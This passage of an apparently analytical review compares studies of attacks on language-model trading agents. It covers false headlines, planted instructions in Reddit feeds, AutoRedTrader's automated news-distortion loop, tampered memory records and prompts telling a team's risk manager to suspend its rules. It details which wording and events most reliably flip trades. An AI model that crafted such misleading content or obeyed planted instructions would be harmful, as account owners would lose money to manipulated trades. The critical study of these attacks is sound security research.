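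The command then never needs to reach the trader or the risk manager. They receive a slanted assessment from another agent, which works much like false news. On this reading, the team's results are compatible with Wang and Saxena's explanation that planted instructions fail when they openly conflict with a model's task and do better when they blend into it.

This remains a conjecture, partly because Wang and Saxena print none of their instruction texts, so readers cannot check how many specified a particular trade. If a text led the agent to drop its policy but didn't specify a trade, the agent's decision might not have changed, and the researchers would have recorded a failure.

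The false articles in the team experiment may also have been weak examples of false news. The sample headlines are about company earnings, and false earnings stories were among the less effective types in Wang and Saxena's tests. Each false article kept the numerical sentiment score of the genuine article it replaced, so an invented disaster could have a mildly positive score. The comparison also partly measures how much influence each analyst has on the rest of the team, because the false articles went to the news analyst and the planted instructions went to the social-media analyst.

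The share of poisoned items changed which attack came out ahead. Na and colleagues repeated the buy-targeted attacks with more of the feed under the attacker's control:

| Share of items poisoned | False articles | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| 80% | 30.6% | 26.8% |

False articles succeeded more often than planted instructions once 40% of the articles were poisoned, and still did at 80%. This is possibly because several invented stories can seem to confirm one another, while repeating a command adds little. Even at 80%, though, false articles succeeded only about 31% of the time, so a larger share of the feed didn't make the team as vulnerable as the single agent. One strong false headline still changed every decision the single agent made after Wang and Saxena had added 240 generic market headlines around it.

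*TradeTrap* also tests both fake news and prompt injection on trading agents, but its injection alters the agent's own decision prompt, which someone who can only publish headlines cannot do. It therefore doesn't provide a third comparison. The direct way to resolve the disagreement between the other two groups would be to run each group's instructions on the other's system, with the same counting rule and share of poisoned items, but neither group has done so.

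## When does a false headline change the trade?

Results for individual texts varied widely around the 61.7% average for false news on a single trading agent. Two of the texts, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned over inflated revenue, changed the simulated decision on all 15 stocks in every run. A slightly edited version of the arrest story changed no decisions. In follow-up tests, Wang and Saxena varied the wording, the event, the agent's position, its trading mode, the company named and the amount of other news. The tests are small, and they overlap because several partly measure whether the story pointed to a different action from the one the agent was already about to take.

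### Wording

To test wording, Wang and Saxena edited five false stories with high success rates, each in several ways. The most striking result came from the arrest story, which changed every decision when it included a named authority and a sign of urgency, but none when either was removed. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%, and length made little difference.

They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility and not to the claim itself. The test can't support a conclusion that strong, because they tried each story on only one stock. They ran each version five times, but here too, repeated runs add little evidence.

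The edits also removed information. One of the phrases counted as a source mentions a trading halt, which is a second event and would matter to any trader. Words like "this morning" show that the news is new, whereas an undated arrest could be months old and already reflected in the share price. A sensible human might also act on the original headline and ignore the edited one.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of forecasting systems, seems to contradict the result about sources. Lu and Zhang added invented articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones. Small open models then searched the collection and estimated the probability of events such as a cryptocurrency company's insolvency. The researchers attributed the same invented articles to major wire services, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the collection. This made almost no difference,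 as the estimates moved towards the attacker's answer by 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points respectively.

One model could easily show both results because the two experiments changed different things, although Wang and Saxena take the contrast to mean that a trading agent weighs signs of attribution that a forecaster ignores. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name on articles of 350 to 500 words, leaving in place any authorities cited in the text. Their system also summarised each article before making a forecast, and the summary may have omitted the publisher's name. In the trading test, the authority was part of a claim only about 30 words long, so deleting it removed much of the evidence.

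False reports don't seem to need a famous source to change newer models' forecasts either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked five recent models to forecast stock returns and placed one invented news report among the five passages they read. The reports named no real journalist or outlet and gave no price figures. Depending on the model, the reports reversed 75% to 97% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way.

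This study also tested a genuine article in the same position, a control that the trading experiments lack. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for the invented one. Any new article therefore has some effect, but most of the effect came from the invented claim. The decisions were forecasts sorted into up, down or no call, so the figures don't measure how many orders would have changed.

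### Events, good and bad

On the second trading day, Wang and Saxena tested 22 false stories about particular kinds of event, three times on each of the 15 stocks.

| Kind of event | Stories | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 4 | 67% |
| Governance, insider purchases and short sellers | 4 | 64% |
| Takeovers, buybacks and other corporate actions | 5 | 58% |
| Market structure, such as unusual options trading | 2 | 54% |
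| Economic data | 1 | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 4 | 46% |
| Vague narrative | 2 | 26% |

Concrete events clearly did better than vague talk about a stock's prospects. The ranking among the concrete events is much less reliable, because each average comes from at most five stories. The regulatory stories ranged from 87%, for a rumour about export controls, to 29%, for an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. That gap is wider than the one between the highest and lowest averages in the table.

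Two of the four regulatory stories report that the Food and Drug Administration has approved or rejected a product, which makes little sense here because none of the 15 companies is a drug maker. The approval story still changed 80% of decisions and the rejection story 71%. Without these two, the regulatory average falls to 58%, level with corporate actions, so regulatory news may have no special influence on this agent. It is more worrying that the agent often acted on a drug ruling about companies that sell oil, phones or films.

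Good news usually changed more decisions than bad news of the same type. A story about strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for one about weak earnings. The figures were 78% for a friendly takeover approach and 40% for a takeover blocked by the government, and 67% for a share buyback and 42% for a dividend cut.

On most stocks, the agent owned nothing and planned to do nothing, so good news gave it a reason to buy, while bad news often changed nothing. This asymmetry doesn't mean that the agent believes good news more readily. Many real accounts would have it too, because they can't sell short. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models through simulated accounts that couldn't sell short. All five models that traded more than a few times bought the stocks with the most positive news, although the news scores had almost no relation to returns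 over the next five days.

When a false story changed the decision, the change was usually in the direction the story suggested. On the second trading day, 87% of the changes were exactly the intended action, a purchase after good news or a sale after bad news. Most of the rest were the cancelled purchases mentioned earlier, and only nine of the 543 changes went in the opposite direction. Changes matched the intended action 97% of the time for governance stories and 52% of the time for vague narratives. Wang and Saxena call the 52% close to chance, but it comes from only about 23 changes, and at least two of the 11 that did not match must have been cancelled purchases.

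The match for bad news may overstate how much the attacker controls actual orders, because the agent's prompt describes selling only as a way to close an existing position.

### What the agent was about to do

In the main test, a panel of fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% on the five it had planned to buy. A single invented fact changed 69% of decisions on the planned holds and 100% on the planned purchases.

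According to Wang and Saxena, the fake panel fails against a planned purchase because the real indicators in the prompt already justify buying. A simpler explanation is that the one panel they print is favourable to the stock, so it gives an agent that is about to buy no reason to do anything else. The invented fact they print is bad news, which can stop a purchase but has less to change when the agent owns nothing. If their other texts of each kind point the same way, the 12% shows mainly that good news rarely stops a purchase, rather than that planned purchases resist fake indicators. Showing the agent favourable and unfavourable versions of the same panel would separate the two explanations.

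The clean decisions also mattered in the team of models that Na and colleagues attacked, where false news worked best when it pushed the team towards what it already did on most other days. Without an attack, the team never bought Tesla and sold it on 45 of 61 days. False articles meant to cause a purchase worked on 3 of the 61 days, while those meant to cause a sale worked on 9 of the 16 days when the team wasn't already selling. The pattern was reversed for Microsoft, which the team bought on 39 of 61 days without an attack. Articles meant to cause a purchase worked on 12 of the 22 days when the team wasn't already buying, and those meant to cause a sale worked on 6 of the 58 days when it wasn't already selling.

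Wang and Saxena tried eight attacks on five stocks. The attacks changed 58% of the agent's decisions when its account was empty, but none when it already held the stock, whether the position was at a profit or a loss.

This result offers shareholders little reassurance. In every case where the agent owned the stock, its clean decision was to sell. If it read about an arrest and sold, the test recorded no change, even if the agent now gave the arrest as its reason. We therefore can't tell from the zero whether the agent ignored the story or believed it. The test also doesn't cover the more ordinary case of an agent that intends to keep its shares.

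Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that such an agent could be vulnerable. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a stock position to three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold the whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

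### Trading mode and choice of stock

The agent's owner can set it to trade aggressively, moderately or conservatively. Wang and Saxena tested ten false stories in each mode on five stocks, on a different date from the main test. The average success rate fell from 70% in aggressive mode to 28% in conservative mode, but results for individual stocks were quite different.

| Stock | Clean decision | Aggressive | Medium | Conservative |
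|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Hold | 73% | 63% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Hold | 83% | 40% | 0% |
| Nvidia | Hold | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | Buy | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Tesla | Buy | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| **Mean** | | **70%** | **55%** | **28%** |

Conservative mode stopped every attack on the three planned holds but protected the two planned purchases no better than medium mode did. On Tesla, attacks worked more often in conservative mode than in aggressive mode. Conservative mode's 28% attack success rate is an average of three stocks at 0% and two at 70%, so a different mix of stocks would have given a very different figure.

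The prompt may explain this. In conservative mode, the agent may trade only when its confidence is high and must otherwise hold. A doubtful story therefore won't start a new trade, but it may lower the agent's confidence enough to cancel a planned one. This explanation is a guess, because the published results don't break the changes down by direction.

The choice of stock also made a large difference in the main test. False news changed 34% of decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon, a wider gap than between the most and least effective kinds of false news. The agent's plans again explain some of this, since false news changed an average of 68% of decisions when the agent planned to hold a stock and 48% when it planned to buy. They don't explain all of it, because the agent planned to hold Microsoft, and its figure was well below the average for such stocks.

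Amazon and Tesla were planned holds in the main test and planned purchases in the trading-mode test, so a stock's exposure may change from one day to the next. For that reason, these figures shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies.

### News about the wrong company

False news about one company rarely changed the agent's decision about another. Wang and Saxena wrote stories about Apple, Tesla and Amazon and showed them unchanged to the agent as it decided on one of six other stocks. Only 7% of decisions changed, and in 14 of the 18 pairings none did.

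All the exceptions involved Nvidia or Alphabet. Stories about each of the three companies changed between 24% and 38% of decisions on Nvidia, and stories about Amazon changed 29% of decisions on Alphabet. Some of these changes could be reasonable. Amazon buys Nvidia's chips and competes with Alphabet in cloud computing, so serious news about Amazon can matter to both.

The agent therefore checks whom a story is about, but it catches only a wrong name, not a missing one. The two stories that succeeded on every stock refer only to "this company", and the agent took them to be about whichever stock it was considering. Their success rate remained 100% when the researchers added the ticker. The drug rulings show that a correct name can lead the agent to accept an implausible event.

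Wang also gave agents the wrong headlines, but measured the quality of their trades rather than whether the trades changed. Two models traded with another stock's news in place of the right news, and their decisions were no worse. The agents may well have acted on the wrong headlines, so the result suggests only that the right ones had been of little use to them.

### The rest of the feed

The 240 extra real headlines mentioned in the previous section did not stop the false one from changing the trade. Wang and Saxena also tried 12, 60 and 120 extra headlines, on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia, and the false story changed the decision in all 60 runs.

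However, the padding was very weak competition for the false story because it was twelve invented headlines about the general economy, repeated up to twenty times. None was about the company or contradicted the story. The test shows that volume alone doesn't protect this agent, but real coverage of the same company might.

There is some evidence that relevant material dilutes a false story. In experiments by Zhang and Stadie, the invented article changed 60% of decisions when it was one of five passages. In two larger forecasting systems, where each model ran its own searches and the article was one of about 22 passages, it changed 39% and 46% of the individual models' decisions. This reduction is modest given that the models had about four times as many passages to read.

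Nobody has tested how a trading agent reacts to a false story and a genuine denial together. The closest experiment is another by Zhang and Stadie, who gave forecasting systems two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. The systems detected the conflict but still produced a confident forecast that followed one of the articles, where Zhang and Stadie had expected cautious forecasts close to zero. Reversing the order of the articles could reverse the forecast. A denial may work better because it addresses the false claim directly, which neither invented article did. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an agent would become cautious just because its sources conflict.

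The opposite of dilution is a feed with more false items in it. In the purchase-targeted tests by Na and colleagues, the overall success rate rose with the share of false articles, as the previous section showed, but the results for the five assets are far less regular. This table converts the percentages for each asset into days:

| Asset | Days without a clean purchase | Successes at 10% | At 40% | At 80% |
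|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 30 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Nvidia | 25 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Tesla | 61 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Bitcoin | 45 | 7 | 13 | 18 |

Adding false articles helped the attack at first, but doubling their share of the feed from 40% to 80% added almost nothing. The success rate rose with each increase only for Bitcoin and Tesla. For Microsoft, it fell when false articles made up most of the feed, though the drop amounts to five days and could be chance. Tesla supplies a third of all the days and keeps the overall rate low, because the team's decisions leaned so strongly against buying it. Without Tesla, the success rates are 26%, 39% and 39% as the share of false articles rises.

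Lu and Zhang saw a steadier increase in their forecasting systems as the number of invented articles grew. Of the forecasts that could be moved across the 50% line, one invented article moved 56%, five moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Part of this comes from the models' instability, since rerunning the same question with no invented articles moved 12%, and five balanced articles moved 30%. The design of the systems probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the forecasters, a few planted articles could make up most of what the model read. In the trading team, the false articles reached only one of the four analysts, however many articles were planted.

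### Who controls these conditions?

Someone who can only publish headlines chooses the event, the wording, the company and the day. These choices can account for the whole range from 0% to 100% on Wang and Saxena's agent. The outsider doesn't control what the agent is about to do, but can make an informed guess because the agent follows trends in public prices. The guess would be much less reliable if the agent also used private data or an unusual trading policy.

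The owner decides how readily the agent trades, whether it can sell short, what else it reads and how many models assess the news before an order. The known effects of these settings vary widely from day to day. Conservative mode stopped every attack on stocks that the agent planned to leave alone, but failed in 70% of runs on stocks the agent was about to buy. An owner can't control when false news arrives, so a setting that works only when the agent plans no trade needs another protection alongside it.

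## Can small distortions of true news mislead an agent over many trading days?

Small distortions of true news can probably mislead a trading agent over many days, but the evidence is weaker than for invented headlines. In the most direct test, an agent made a different decision on 16 of 60 simulated days when its store of Bitcoin news contained distorted items. Some of those changes may have come from other parts of the attack or from the agent's instability. Another long test used dramatic invented stories, and its results are hard to interpret because it lacks an important control.

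### One word in a tweet

Researchers were distorting real posts before language models were used to trade. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. They left the real tweet unchanged and added a quote tweet (a repost with the user's own text) that copied it with one word replaced by a near-synonym. They used a search program to choose the tweet, the word and the replacement.

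The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The ranges below come from two versions of the search program.

| Model | Predictions changed by a random edit | Predictions changed by a chosen edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 11.8–16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 14.1–16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5–19.7% |

The random edits, which serve as a control, were more than half as effective on FinLSTM as the chosen edits. Much of that model's apparent weakness was therefore a tendency to change its prediction whenever the input changed slightly.

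Some of the replacements made no sense. In a sample tweet about the mining company BHP, the attack changed "filled" to "exercised", which gave readers no false information about the company. The attack relied on how the networks represented words, so it is more like substituting look-alike letters than spreading false news.

Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who bought the stocks that Stocknet expected to rise and sold them a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the original $10,000 left without the attack and 43% with it. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives slightly different final values, $7,000 and $3,800, but the same gap of $3,200. The strategy lost 25% or 30% of the money even without the attack, depending on the source. According to the IBM article, academics built the models, and traders probably didn't use them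 directly.

In the same article, one of the researchers claims that an attacker needs no access to the investor's model. The experiments don't show this, because the search program used the target model's internal calculations to choose its edits. The success rates also cover only predictions that would have been correct without the attack, and a real attacker couldn't know in advance which those were.

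These networks made each prediction afresh from recent tweets and prices, so the two-year loss came from many separate one-day errors. An agent that remembers what it has read could also carry an error from one day to the next.

### How AutoRedTrader distorts the news

*AutoRedTrader*, the system that Liu and colleagues built, attacks an agent that decides once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. The agent searches a store of news for relevant items and keeps what it finds in memory, along with summaries and its own earlier outputs.

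The attack starts from a genuine article. Suppose Halden Tools has raised its profit forecast by 8% because European orders grew. A language model might change the 8%, give a different reason for the increase, attach figures from another quarter or make the tone gloomier. It might also replace profit with revenue, attribute the news to a competitor or turn good news into bad.

The system then automatically measures how close the new version is to the original and estimates how easily a detector would recognise it as misinformation. If the item passes both checks, the system adds it to the agent's store alongside the genuine news. Otherwise, the system rewrites it in another style and tries again.

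The distortions change little of the wording but often change the meaning substantially. Changes to dollar amounts, for example, are supposed to be about 50% or more. Some accepted items may also differ greatly from the original, because the published algorithm repeats the detector check after the rewriting step but not the similarity check.

Once the agent has read the news and decided, the system compares the decision with the clean decision for that day. If the two differ, it credits the kinds of distortion it used and chooses them more often later. A kind of distortion $s$ with $h_s$ past successes gets this weight and probability:

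$$w_s = 1 + \alpha h_s, \qquad P(s) = \frac{w_s}{\sum_{s'} w_{s'}}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how much past success counts. Liu and colleagues don't state the value they used, so this example sets it to 0.5 and invents the successes:

| Distortion | Past successes | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cause | 4 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Changed figure | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Changed timing | 0 | 1.0 | 18% |

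At the start, each would have had a probability of one third. If changing the cause works again, its weight rises to 3.5 and its probability to 58%. Because of the 1 in the formula, the system still sometimes tries changing the timing, even though that has never worked.

The rule counts successes but ignores failures. Suppose the four successes for changed causes took 20 attempts, while the one success for changed figures took two. The rule would still favour changed causes, although changed figures had a higher success rate. A few lucky successes early on can therefore make the rule keep favouring a mediocre distortion. If the agent reads several planted items on the same day, it is also unclear which one changed its decision.

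### Sixteen days out of sixty

Liu and colleagues tested the system on Bitcoin data from 1 March to 29 April 2023, adding distorted news every day. Planted items made up 69.00% of what the agent retrieved, and 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%) changed. All the exposure rates in the study fit a total of 300 retrieved items, which would mean the agent retrieved five items a day, usually including three or four planted ones.

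The algorithm tries to produce a distorted version of every genuine article in the collection. That is far more control over an agent's reading than someone with a few social media accounts could have over a real news feed. In the main test by Na and colleagues, by comparison, false articles made up only 10% of what one analyst in the team retrieved.

Liu and colleagues compared their system, *AutoRedTrader*, with three general-purpose methods, which they adapted to financial news. AutoRedTeamer generates attacks on language models automatically, Pliny is a set of prompts for getting around a model's safety rules, and LIFE is a method for generating fake news. They also tested *AutoRedTrader* with one part removed at a time. The table converts the percentages of changed decisions into days.

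| Run | Retrieved items that were planted | Days with a changed decision | Return over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | none | 23.50% |
| **Full AutoRedTrader** | 69.00% | 16 | 22.27% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 13 | 44.18% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 10 | 52.73% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 9 | 39.86% |
| No changes to the agent's prompt | 63.33% | 14 | 39.36% |
| No feedback from earlier days | 64.00% | 13 | 40.13% |
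| No distortion, only rewriting | 58.33% | 13 | 38.21% |
| No rewriting | 66.00% | 11 | 21.64% |
| No similarity or detector checks | 63.00% | 11 | 34.61% |

The agent retrieved more of LIFE's items than of any other method's, but LIFE's items changed the fewest decisions. An attack therefore has to do more than get the agent to retrieve a false item.

The ranking of the methods is much less certain. *AutoRedTrader* beat its closest rival by three days. Even its seven-day lead over LIFE would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the two methods were equally good and the days were independent. The days aren't independent, because the agent carries its memory and position from one day to the next, so the evidence is even weaker. The same caution applies to the runs with a part removed, where the differences are only two to five days.

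All three rival methods changed the agent's decisions but raised its return. The full attack lowered the return by 1.23 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues treat as supporting evidence that the misinformation did harm. But this small loss could easily be due to chance, since seven of the nine attacked runs earned more than the agent did without an attack.

### How much did the distorted news contribute?

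One part of *AutoRedTrader* adds text to the agent's own prompt to make the agent, for instance, overconfident or unusually afraid of losses. An outsider who writes or alters headlines can't do this. Without the added text, the exposure rate was 63.33%, and 23.33% of decisions changed (14 of 60). This 23.33% is a fairer estimate of what news alone can do than the 26.67% measured with the added text, and it suggests that the prompt changes weren't responsible for most of the effect.

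But even this figure assumes too much access. To learn from earlier days, the attacker must see the agent's decisions and returns and know what the agent would have decided without the attack. An outsider might be able to watch a public trading account, but would need a close copy of the agent to work out what it would have decided otherwise. Without this feedback, the attack changed 13 decisions, but it still altered the agent's prompt. No run removed both the feedback and the prompt changes, so there is no result for an attacker who can only plant news.

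The run without distortions raises a more serious doubt. Its planted items were genuine articles rewritten in another style, and the rewriting prompts included an instruction to preserve the facts. The decision still changed on 13 days, only three fewer than under the full attack.

The altered prompt may explain some of those 13 days. Repetition may explain others, since an agent that retrieves several versions of one article has less room for other news. The agent might also have made different decisions on an identical rerun, but the study reports no second clean run to check this. When Lu and Zhang simply reran their system, 12% of its forecasts changed. At that rate, about seven days would change without any attack, though the two systems are too different for this to be more than an illustration.

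A better control would fill the store with faithful copies of the news and leave the agent's prompt unchanged. If the decision then changed on only two or three days, most of the 14 changed days could reasonably be attributed to distorted news. If it changed on ten, the distortions would have contributed little. Without this test, it is also difficult to interpret the comparison with a price-history defence, which cut the changed days from 16 to 11.

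### Pushing in one direction

Because any changed decision counts as a success, *AutoRedTrader* can push the agent towards buying one day and selling the next, which may help explain why the return hardly changed. Sua and colleagues compared random pressure with steady pressure, using invented social media posts instead of distorted news. They averaged the results over five runs in which a team of models traded Apple stock in a simulation of November 2021.

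When each post was good or bad at random, the month's return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. When every post was bad, the return fell by 0.6 points if those posts made up 15% of what the social media analyst read, by 3.2 points at 30% and by 4.4 points at 75%.

The jump between 15% and 30% may not appear with other stocks or in other months. The difference between random and one-sided posts is easier to believe, because opposite errors partly cancel out, while repeated errors in one direction keep an account in the wrong position. Distortions that always favoured the same trade might therefore cost more than *AutoRedTrader*'s 1.23 points.

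### A month of invented crises

Yan and colleagues tested less subtle false news over a similar period in *TradeTrap*. They replaced the news and social media posts about selected companies with scripted stories of market crises and technological breakthroughs. The simulated agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks during October 2025, with no trading costs.

The researchers call agents that choose their own tools "adaptive" and those that follow a fixed sequence "procedural". They report returns and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns vary. A higher ratio means more return for the risk taken, but a ratio based on one month can be high or low by luck.

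| Run | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest share of the account in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent, no added news | 7.81% | 5.72 | 39% |
| Adaptive agent, genuine news | 11.59% | 4.34 | 80% |
| Adaptive agent, false news | 5.26% | 3.20 | 77% |
| Procedural agent, false news | 5.83% | 6.76 | 19% |

The original table labels both false-news runs "News + Tampered". "Tampered" presumably refers to the news itself and not to other data, since the researchers describe keeping prices, account records and the execution of trades genuine.

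A separate experiment falsified prices as well as social media posts. When the adaptive agent saw a false crash of about 60% in Microsoft and Apple, it bought both. The next day, the false prices rebounded and the agent sold everything. A day later, it wrongly recorded that it still owned nine Apple shares. An attacker would need control of the agent's data tools to falsify this data, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of headlines alone.

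With false news alone, the adaptive agent earned 6.33 percentage points less than with genuine news. That gap combines the effect of the false stories with the effect of losing the real news they replaced. The agent earned only 2.55 points less than the agent with no added news. Yan and colleagues report a single result for each condition, and an agent puts up to 80% of its money in one stock, so one good or bad trade could account for either gap.

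The procedural agent looks more resistant, with a decent return and the highest Sharpe ratio in the table. Yan and colleagues describe its return as close to the clean baseline, but the fake-news test includes no run of this agent with genuine news. In their other experiments, it earned only 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack. If those runs are comparable, its return was about six times as high with false news. An attack would be unlikely to have that effect, so the runs more likely differed in some other way.

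A steady return also doesn't show that the procedural agent recognised the false stories. On average, it kept only 27% of its money in stocks, and its largest position averaged 13% of the account. The adaptive agent under attack had 69% in stocks, and its largest position averaged 41%. If a false story persuaded both agents to keep their largest holdings, and those holdings then fell by 10%, the procedural agent would lose 1.3% of its account and the adaptive agent would lose 4.1%.

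The procedural agent was just as cautious in its clean runs, keeping between 21% and 24% of its money in stocks. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this structure, not to resistance to misinformation, and they observed that it reacted to the invented crash and rebound. To find out whether it discounted false stories, they would need to compare its daily decisions with those it made on genuine news.

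### When an error outlasts the headline

Wang and Saxena reset the agent before every decision in most of their tests, with the exception of one persistent campaign. This makes it easier to link a changed decision to a particular text. In a test over many days, the agent's account and memory also change, so it can keep trading badly after the false item is gone.

Suppose an agent would normally buy Halden shares on Monday and hold them until Friday, but a distorted report on Monday leads it to wait. If it buys on Tuesday instead, two of its decisions differ from those it would have made with the original report, although only one report misled it. If it never buys, only Monday's decision differs, because the agent chooses "hold" for the rest of the week with or without the distortion. But its returns differ every day because it is holding cash instead of shares.

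The 16 changed days in the *AutoRedTrader* test could therefore include fewer than 16 successful deceptions. They could also omit days when the agent held the wrong position because of an earlier deception. Comparing the two accounts' holdings each day, as well as their decisions, would reveal both problems.

Memory can also prolong an error. The agent in that test might retrieve a distorted article again weeks later, or reread a conclusion it drew from it. Adding a correction to the news store would not necessarily remove that conclusion. Because Liu and colleagues planted new items every day, their results can't separate the effect of old news from that of fresh news. They could have stopped the attack after 30 days and checked how quickly the agent's decisions returned to normal.

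Other experiments in *TradeTrap* show how much damage lasting false information can do, although the attacker had inside access. When Yan and colleagues added invented trades to the adaptive agent's stored records, its monthly return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%. They also made the procedural agent's records always show that it owned a certain stock. The agent kept selling shares it didn't have, built up a large short position in a rising market and lost about 61% of the account. A headline can't rewrite account records, but it can leave a false conclusion in the agent's memory. None of these experiments measured how long such a conclusion keeps affecting trades.

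## What do the wrong trades cost, and who could profit?

A wrong trade can cost the account's owner money, earn money or make no difference, and the three studies that measured the effect in dollars differ on which is usual. Rizvani and colleagues found that altering one stock's headlines for one day lowered a fourteen-month return by more than three percentage points on average. Na and colleagues found that the typical changed decision cost nothing, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation, two months of false good news left the victims richer on average. None of the attackers in these experiments traded, so they made no money.

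### One day's headlines and fourteen months of returns

With unaltered headlines, the sentiment pipeline returned 19.22%, or about $192,000 on its simulated $1 million. The table shows how much that return changed when one stock's headlines were altered on one day.

| Change in final return, in percentage points | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Worst run | −17.7 (Tesla, 28 February 2024) | −17.7 (Tesla, 28 February 2024) |
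| Best run | +4.58 (Nvidia, 29 February 2024) | not reported |

Look-alike letters reduce profit by an average of $36,700, nearly a fifth of what the clean run earned. The worst run earned $177,000 less than the clean run but still finished about $15,000 ahead. That is a drop of 17.7 percentage points in the total return over fourteen months, not in annual returns as the paper's abstract says. An owner would have trouble noticing these losses, because the average attacked account still gained more than 15% and a live system has no clean run for comparison.

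Some of the runs with look-alike letters ended with a higher return, but losses far outweighed gains. The average change was −3.67 points, and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 4.46 points. Write $L$ for the losses and $G$ for the gains, each averaged over all runs:

$$G - L = -3.67, \qquad G + L = 4.46 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \approx 4.07,\ G \approx 0.40$$

Across all ten stocks, losing headlines to look-alike letters cost slightly more than reversing them with hidden text. This is odd, because reversing good news should cost more than deleting it if the damage comes from misjudging the news. Reversal did cost more on Nvidia, where the average loss was $32,200 from hidden text and $17,200 from look-alike letters.

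In the worst cases, two quite different edits produced the same loss on the same stock and day. Most likely both cancelled the same Tesla trade, and the two replays were identical from then on. The $177,000 loss would then measure the effects of missing one trade, and we could learn little from it about either edit.

That trade probably didn't lose so much by itself. If the pipeline put a tenth of its capital into each position, Tesla's price would have had to move by 177% to account for the loss. The paper doesn't give the fraction, but unless it was very large, most of the loss came from later trades that the first change had displaced. The dates fit this explanation, since the best and worst runs began on consecutive days in the first month of the test, when a change had the most time to affect later trades.

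### The attack or the account?

Rizvani and colleagues describe no runs with a random or harmless one-day change, so we can't subtract the effect of an ordinary disturbance from these losses. Their other results suggest that this effect would be large.

The version of the pipeline without news earned 11.3 points less than the full version, yet deleting one day's news about one stock lowered the return by up to 17.7 points. One day's headlines about Tesla can hardly be worth more than fourteen months of headlines about ten stocks. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the two versions separately, but the larger drop is hard to explain unless small changes can greatly alter the account's later results.

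The researchers also rebuilt the pipeline with nine other language models and attacked each version. The average changes below ignore direction.

| Model reading the news | Clean return | Average change, look-alike letters | Average change, hidden text | Worst loss from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| **FinBERT** | 19.2% | 4.46 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 16.3 |
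| O3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 4o | 16.3% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 15.4 |

The nine alternatives averaged 16.6% without an attack. FinBERT's attacked runs averaged about 15.6% with look-alike letters and 16.0% with hidden text, about as much as GPT-5 earned without an attack. If FinBERT's 19.22% was partly luck, almost any disturbance would tend to lower its return towards the middle of this range. That could produce an average loss of around three points, and far more losses than gains, even if the edits were no more harmful than a random change.

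FinBERT's high return may instead reflect skill. The only model that beat it, FinLLaMA, is also specialised in finance, but so is FinGPT, which earned 17.0%. Knowing whether the attacks raised or lowered returns in the other nine pipelines would help to settle this. If luck explains FinBERT's losses, attacks on the versions with the lowest clean returns should have raised returns about as often as they lowered them. The paper reports only the average size of the changes.

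The effect of look-alike letters also suggests that the size of the loss has little to do with the news. These letters made some models lose far more headlines than others, but for all ten pipelines, the average change divided by the share of headlines lost was between 4.4 and 6 points. Losing a headline seems to have disturbed the account by about the same amount whichever model read the rest.

The edits changed outcomes in this simulation, but the 3.67-point loss is specific to this account, so it isn't a general estimate of what a misread headline costs. An owner with a less sensitive system might lose much less.

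### Changed decisions that move no money

The single-decision backtest by Na and colleagues keeps the team's clean decisions for the rest of the quarter, so an error can't spread. Its $100,000 account trades one asset and pays no trading costs. Two of the attacks below need only web content, and the other three need access to the prompt or input of an agent on the team.

| Attack | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per changed decision |
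|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Planted instructions in Reddit posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| Researcher told to argue for one side | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Trader told to invert its conclusions | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |
| Risk manager told to suspend its rules | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |

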